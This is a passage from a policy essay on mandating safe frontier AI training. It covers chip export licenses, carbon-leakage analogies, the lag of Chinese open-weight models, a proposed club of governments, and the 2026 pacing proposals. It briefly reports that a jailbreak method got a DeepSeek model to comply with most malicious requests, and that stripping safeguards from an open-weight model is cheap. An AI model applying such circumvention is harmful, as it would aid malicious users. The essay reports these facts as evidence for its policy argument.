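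That threat takes time to work, because chips keep running after the supply stops. The developer could carry on with its existing chips for a year or two, but it would fall further behind as its rivals bought faster chips in larger numbers.

### A license with a safety condition

The current controls have little to do with how safely a developer trains. A Chinese laboratory needs a license however careful it is, while an American one operating in Malaysia may not need one even if it is careless. The government's purpose is to deny computing power to a rival, ideally all of it. A safety mandate should instead supply chips to any developer that meets the standard, because the prospect of getting them persuades developers to comply. A laboratory that expects a refusal whatever it does has no reason to spend money on safety tests.

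The Bureau already attaches conditions to some licenses. In 2024 it created a program to approve data centers in advance if they met standards for physical security and cybersecurity, and exporters could then ship chips to them without a separate license each time, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains. The Diffusion Rule offered larger quotas for similar commitments. Sales of H200 chips to China also depend on security requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). All these conditions concern the security of the hardware and who can use it, but a license could also include conditions on training.

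For example, an operator in Malaysia might apply to import 100,000 H100 chips. The license could let the operator host training runs of more than 10^26 operations only for developers that test their models at set points and show the results to an approved evaluator. If a developer skipped a test, the operator would have to stop the run. If the operator let the run continue, it would lose its license and could not buy the next generation of chips.

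The operator could enforce this without seeing the developer's code or data, because its billing records show how much computing each customer rents. At 40 percent of top speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours on H100s, or about a month for the whole site. The European Commission cannot determine how much computing was used by examining a finished model, so chip licenses could fill a gap in a rule on sales. A developer could try to hide a run by dividing it among several operators, but the operators could compare records, and splitting a run makes training slower.

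A license can only do this where exporters need one. Training inside the United States involves no export, so Congress would have to cover it with an ordinary law. To apply the condition worldwide, the Bureau would also need to require licenses for chips going to France, Japan and Canada, which is close to what the Trump administration rejected in the Diffusion Rule. Since export law exists to protect national security and foreign policy, the government would have to argue that an unsafe training run in a friendly country threatens American security. That argument is plausible for a model that could attack computer networks anywhere, but a developer might challenge it in court.

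### Other chips, smuggling and better methods

When Richardson and colleagues collected their data, American chips were hard to replace, and every AI project that disclosed its processors used American designs. Today, developers could do a fairly large training run without them. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. If it uses Huawei's own chips, as seems likely, it could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Non-American chips may already be good enough to train a model that American states would regulate, though not one as large as the leading American developers can train.

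Export controls encourage countries to look for alternatives. In April 2025, seven Republican senators warned that the Diffusion Rule would push countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes that came without American conditions. Some countries might also choose those substitutes to avoid a safety condition, particularly if they suspected that the United States was using it to protect American companies.

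Some chips also reach barred buyers through intermediaries that conceal their destination. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers were examining a Singapore investigation of this kind when the November rule took effect. Smuggling is a bigger problem for a control meant to deny a rival any chips than for a mandate on frontier training. A few thousand smuggled chips can be useful to a laboratory, but a frontier run needs far more, all working and connected at a site with a great deal of power.

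More efficient training could weaken these controls in the long run. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a tenth, a run that once took 100,000 chips would take 10,000. A laboratory could more easily smuggle 10,000 chips, buy them from China or rent them without attracting attention. It could need even fewer if it distilled a leading model. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls.

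How serious this problem is depends on the mandate's purpose. A rule aimed at the most capable models of the day could remain effective, because the leading developers tend to spend their savings on larger runs and so will probably keep needing huge numbers of chips. A rule meant to keep a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, away from careless people would become less effective as that ability became cheaper to train.

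### One government's decision

Whether export controls can reach training abroad also depends on US policy at the time. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government published a worldwide licensing system, announced that it would not enforce that system, relaxed restrictions on chip sales to China, and then tightened the rules on rented computing. The June order began with a letter that gave no reasons and ended in a negotiated settlement.

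The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the president now controls the release of powerful models without explicit authority from Congress. Two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and waited for the administration to agree before releasing it widely. The think tank accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but fears this administration could use this power to reward its friends and punish its critics. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when Lutnick's letter arrived, so people could reasonably wonder whether the order was about safety.

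Other governments noticed how quickly Washington had cut off their citizens. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called the power to do this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Each country that responds by investing in its own chips and models slightly weakens Washington's leverage over training abroad, and an order that seems arbitrary gives countries more reason to invest than a published safety standard would.

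An unpredictable policy also gives developers little reason to change how they train. A developer deciding whether to add months of testing to its next run needs to know that its access to chips will still depend on those tests when the run ends. If it expects the condition to disappear after an election, or thinks it could negotiate an exemption, it may wait. Congress could make the policy more stable by writing the conditions into a statute and letting courts review refusals. Even then, developers could lobby to have the statute relaxed, as the carmakers did in the 1970s.

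## If regulated developers comply, does the work pass to rivals outside the rule?

Even if every developer under a mandate complies and none moves, developers outside it can take over some of the work. Climate economists call this kind of shift leakage. When a European steel mill has to pay for its carbon emissions, its steel costs more, and some customers switch to a foreign mill that pays nothing. Some of the emissions that Europe prevented then come from the foreign mill instead.

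The leakage rate is the increase in emissions outside the rule divided by the reduction inside it. If Europe cuts 100 tonnes and foreign emissions rise by 15, the rate is 15 percent and the rule has still prevented 85 tonnes. If the foreign mills are much dirtier, the rate can exceed 100 percent, which means the rule increases total emissions.

Most estimates are far below that. *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 25 studies, most of which simulated a carbon price in a model of the world economy. Leakage was usually between 5 and 25 percent, with an average of 14. Studies of actual trade have had mixed results. *Does the EU ETS cause carbon leakage in European manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence that Europe's carbon price had shifted trade, but the price was low for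 much of the period and heavy industry got most of its permits free. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that countries with emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8 percent more carbon, in the form of goods, from countries without them.

Leakage can also happen without any mill losing a customer. If Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more.

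### The carbon border charge

The free permits limited leakage, but they also gave mills less reason to cut emissions. The EU is phasing them out by 2034 and replacing them with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. Since January 2026 it has covered steel, cement, aluminum, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. An importer must declare the emissions released in making the goods and, from 2027, buy certificates at a price tied to that of European permits. The importer pays less if the producer has already paid a carbon price at home.

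Like the American rule on shrimp, the charge makes the production process a condition of sale. It removes the foreign mill's advantage inside Europe, but a European mill that exports to Brazil still competes there with mills that pay nothing. The charge also cannot stop leakage through fuel prices. In the simulations that Branger and Quirion reviewed, border charges reduced average leakage from 14 percent to 6 percent.

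### New cars and old ones

The US emissions standards did not need such a charge because they applied to imports from the start. A buyer in Ohio could not avoid the cost of a catalytic converter by choosing a Toyota over a Chevrolet.

But the buyer could keep an old car. Howard Gruenspecht argued in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982) that stricter standards for new cars raise their price, so people keep older, dirtier cars for longer. That leakage shrank as the old cars wore out.

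A US rule on the sale of AI models would treat a Chinese developer much as the Clean Air Act treated Honda. If Alibaba sold access to a model in Ohio, it would have to meet the same standard as OpenAI. The rule would not cover a Brazilian company using the same model in São Paulo, and it would do little about copies that Americans had already downloaded. Those copies are like the old cars, except that they become outdated rather than wear out.

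### American companies that use Chinese models

Many American companies already run such copies. In a joint report in November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that companies from start-ups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems.

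According to the report, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

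A ban on sales by Alibaba would not have affected Airbnb's assistant, because Alibaba had sold Airbnb nothing. To cover the assistant, Congress would have to regulate Airbnb or the company that hosts its servers. Even then, officials might not know which model a company was using. As the House committees point out, a company can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

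Other companies have switched to save money. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that Coinbase and Shopify have also used Chinese models. These cases show that some customers will change models over price, and a mandate that made American models more expensive would presumably persuade more of them to switch. They are not leakage from a mandate, since the United States had no mandate on training.

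The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and build up American alternatives. They warn that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, 2026). They compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. In September, Congress had also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

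Such a ban would reduce leakage in the parts of the American economy it covered. But it would exclude Chinese models however carefully their developers had trained them, so it would give Alibaba no reason to train more safely. A rule closer to the carbon border charge would admit a model from any country if its developer could show it had met the standard.

### How far behind are the open models?

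How much work would pass to outsiders depends on how good their models are. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability. Its best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.2, came 3.4 months after the first closed model to reach the same level. The gap had been nearly ten months around December 2024. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index. For cybersecurity, it estimated a gap of six to seven months in October.

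These figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen. The comparisons also leave out either side's unreleased models.

The House chairs dispute that Chinese models are still "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That lag is not much shorter than Epoch AI's estimate, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a lag of that length is safe. Anyone can download Zhipu's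 model, and the chairs estimate that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

Closed developers may keep some lead over the makers of open models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers can train continuously on user feedback, which the makers of open models can't easily do, and that their revenue pays for further investment.

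### "A gift to China"

Opponents of a mandate often argue that it would give China the lead in AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacked a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the whole industry, and sided with President Trump's view of AI as a contest that somebody will win. Opponents who argue this way say that a mandate would slow only the developers who obey it, that dangerous abilities would still arrive a few months later from companies that answer to the Chinese Communist Party, and that Americans would have weaker tools to defend themselves. Kitson reports that critics made much the same complaint after Washington restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in June 2026.

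Some people who hold this view favor regulation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the most powerful systems could help an authoritarian government repress its citizens and alter the balance of power between countries. It also warns that a close race would lead companies to skip safety measures and make governments reluctant to require them.

If Chinese developers take fewer precautions, the work that passes to them becomes more dangerous, just as steel production causes more pollution when it moves to a dirtier mill. Anthropic cites evidence that suggests they do take fewer. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a US government test that used a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with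 these companies, but the compliance rates come from a government body.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI consists of. A country could have a slightly better model and still be behind in manufacturing, energy or engineers, which also determine military strength. Bauschard finds that the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. The objection is strongest if a model advantage of a few months can decide a conflict, which nobody has shown.

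### Is there a lead to spend?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he thinks the industry can slow down enough to be careful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarizes the reply to critics as an argument that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

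A three-month lead would leave time for some precautions but not many. A developer that trained four models a year, one after another, would lose about two months a year if a mandate added two weeks to each. Rivals who kept their own pace would catch up in about a year and a half. Tests that ran alongside training without interrupting it would use up much less of the lead. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese developers from copying American models, but this is a forecast, and the company would benefit from both measures.

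The calculation also assumes that rivals would keep their pace if the leaders slowed. They might not if much of their progress comes from distilling American models. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. A mandate that delayed an American model's release would also delay any copying of it, but a rule that restricted only the developer's internal use and left the model on sale would not. There is good evidence that distillation happens, but it doesn't show how far behind Chinese developers would be without it.

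Chinese developers also need American chips. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei's chips would provide only 4 percent as much computing performance as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories have named the shortage of computing power as a chief obstacle. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to chips and the tools to make them is the most important factor governments can control in closing the gap. Yet Chinese developers got within a few months of the frontier despite the shortage, so export controls may delay them less than the production figures suggest.

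Chips could also cause leakage in the same way as cheap coal. If American developers needed fewer chips because a mandate delayed their training, the price would fall and developers elsewhere could buy more. Export controls would limit this for Chinese companies, but not for unregulated developers in friendly countries.

China may restrict its own models, too. It has required companies to register public chatbots since 2023, though those rules mostly concern political content. The House committees write that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best ones private. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both countries as tightening control over frontier models. If China kept its best models at home, fewer American customers could switch to them. But that would not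 make Chinese developers train more carefully or answer the military side of the objection.

### A club of governments

Governments could reduce leakage by adopting the mandate together. The economist William Nordhaus proposed something similar for the climate in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all goods from nonmembers. Nordhaus found in simulations that countries have a strong reason to stay out of a voluntary agreement and let others bear the cost, but that even a small tariff could persuade many to join.

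An AI club could work by controlling access to its members' markets. Members would agree on rules for frontier training, such as tests at set points during a run, and admit only models whose developers had followed them. A developer that wanted to sell anything in the club would have to train all its frontier models under the rules, including those it never sold. Members would accept one another's inspections, so a developer would have to pass only once. An outside developer could qualify by letting an approved evaluator observe its training, much as a steel importer gets credit for a carbon price paid abroad.

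To show which governments would have to join, the table uses invented incomes for two developers. The American developer earns 50% of its income in the United States, 30% in allied countries such as Japan and the members of the EU, 20% elsewhere, and nothing in China. The Chinese developer earns 75% in China, 5% in the United States, 5% in the allied countries and 15% elsewhere. The last column uses Epoch AI's figures on AI clusters for May 2025.

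| Members of the club | What the American developer would lose if excluded | What the Chinese developer would lose if excluded | Share of AI computing in member countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US allies only | 30 | 5 | Up to 10% |
| United States only | 50 | 5 | 75% |
| United States and allies | 80 | 10 | 75–85% |
| United States and China | 50 | 80 | 90% |
| All of these | 80 | 85 | 90–100% |

If the rules cost each developer 40, the allies alone could not make the American developer comply, but the United States could. It could also regulate the developer as an American company and inspect most of its data centers. For now, a club would therefore bind most frontier training if it included the United States, but very little otherwise.

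The allies would still be useful because they are the most likely places for an American developer to move its training, and because Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan hold essential parts of the chip supply. If they joined, the club could deny developers that ignored its rules access to chips as well as customers.

No club in the table could use its market to bind the Chinese developer unless China joined. Beijing might join if it feared losing control of AI as much as Washington did, but each government would want proof that the other's laboratories were complying, and neither would readily let the other's inspectors into its data centers. The White House took a small step in this direction in September 2026, when it announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Governments can use a hotline to warn each other about accidents, but not to check how developers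 train their models.

Open-weight models would be a problem for any club. Members could forbid businesses from running uncertified models, but people elsewhere could still download them, and so could criminals inside the club.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter would not bind any developer, but the members of a club would need such tools to slow down together and check that the others had done so.

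Amodei published a three-step plan in September. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call within a day, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly opposed slowing down two days before, and neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea.

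At the end of that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It created no binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

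On November 30 Amodei proposed legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, undergo outside tests and audits, and admit resident evaluators. The government could block dangerous training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that the rules would apply to all frontier AI companies. In practice Congress could enforce them against American developers and perhaps foreign ones that sell in the United States, but not against a laboratory that trains and sells only in China.

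*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks and will try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delay binds only Anthropic, and one company can do little to slow the field if its rivals carry on.

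OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on the same day as Amodei. They suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits would bind only the laboratories that agreed to them. Those laboratories would also need a measure of ability they all trusted to tell when a model had reached a limit, as would a club of governments that set such limits.

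Some opponents distrust the companies behind these plans. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, called Amodei's bill "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition is pushing companies to take risks but does not want them to regulate themselves, especially if the company that is winning leads the effort. A binding law answers part of Karpf's complaint, though a company that helps write it can still shape it in its own favor.

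Cooperation between the companies also carries a legal risk. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Companies that slow down because a statute requires it would be much safer from such a claim.

Congress may become more willing to pass an AI bill. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. But President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.
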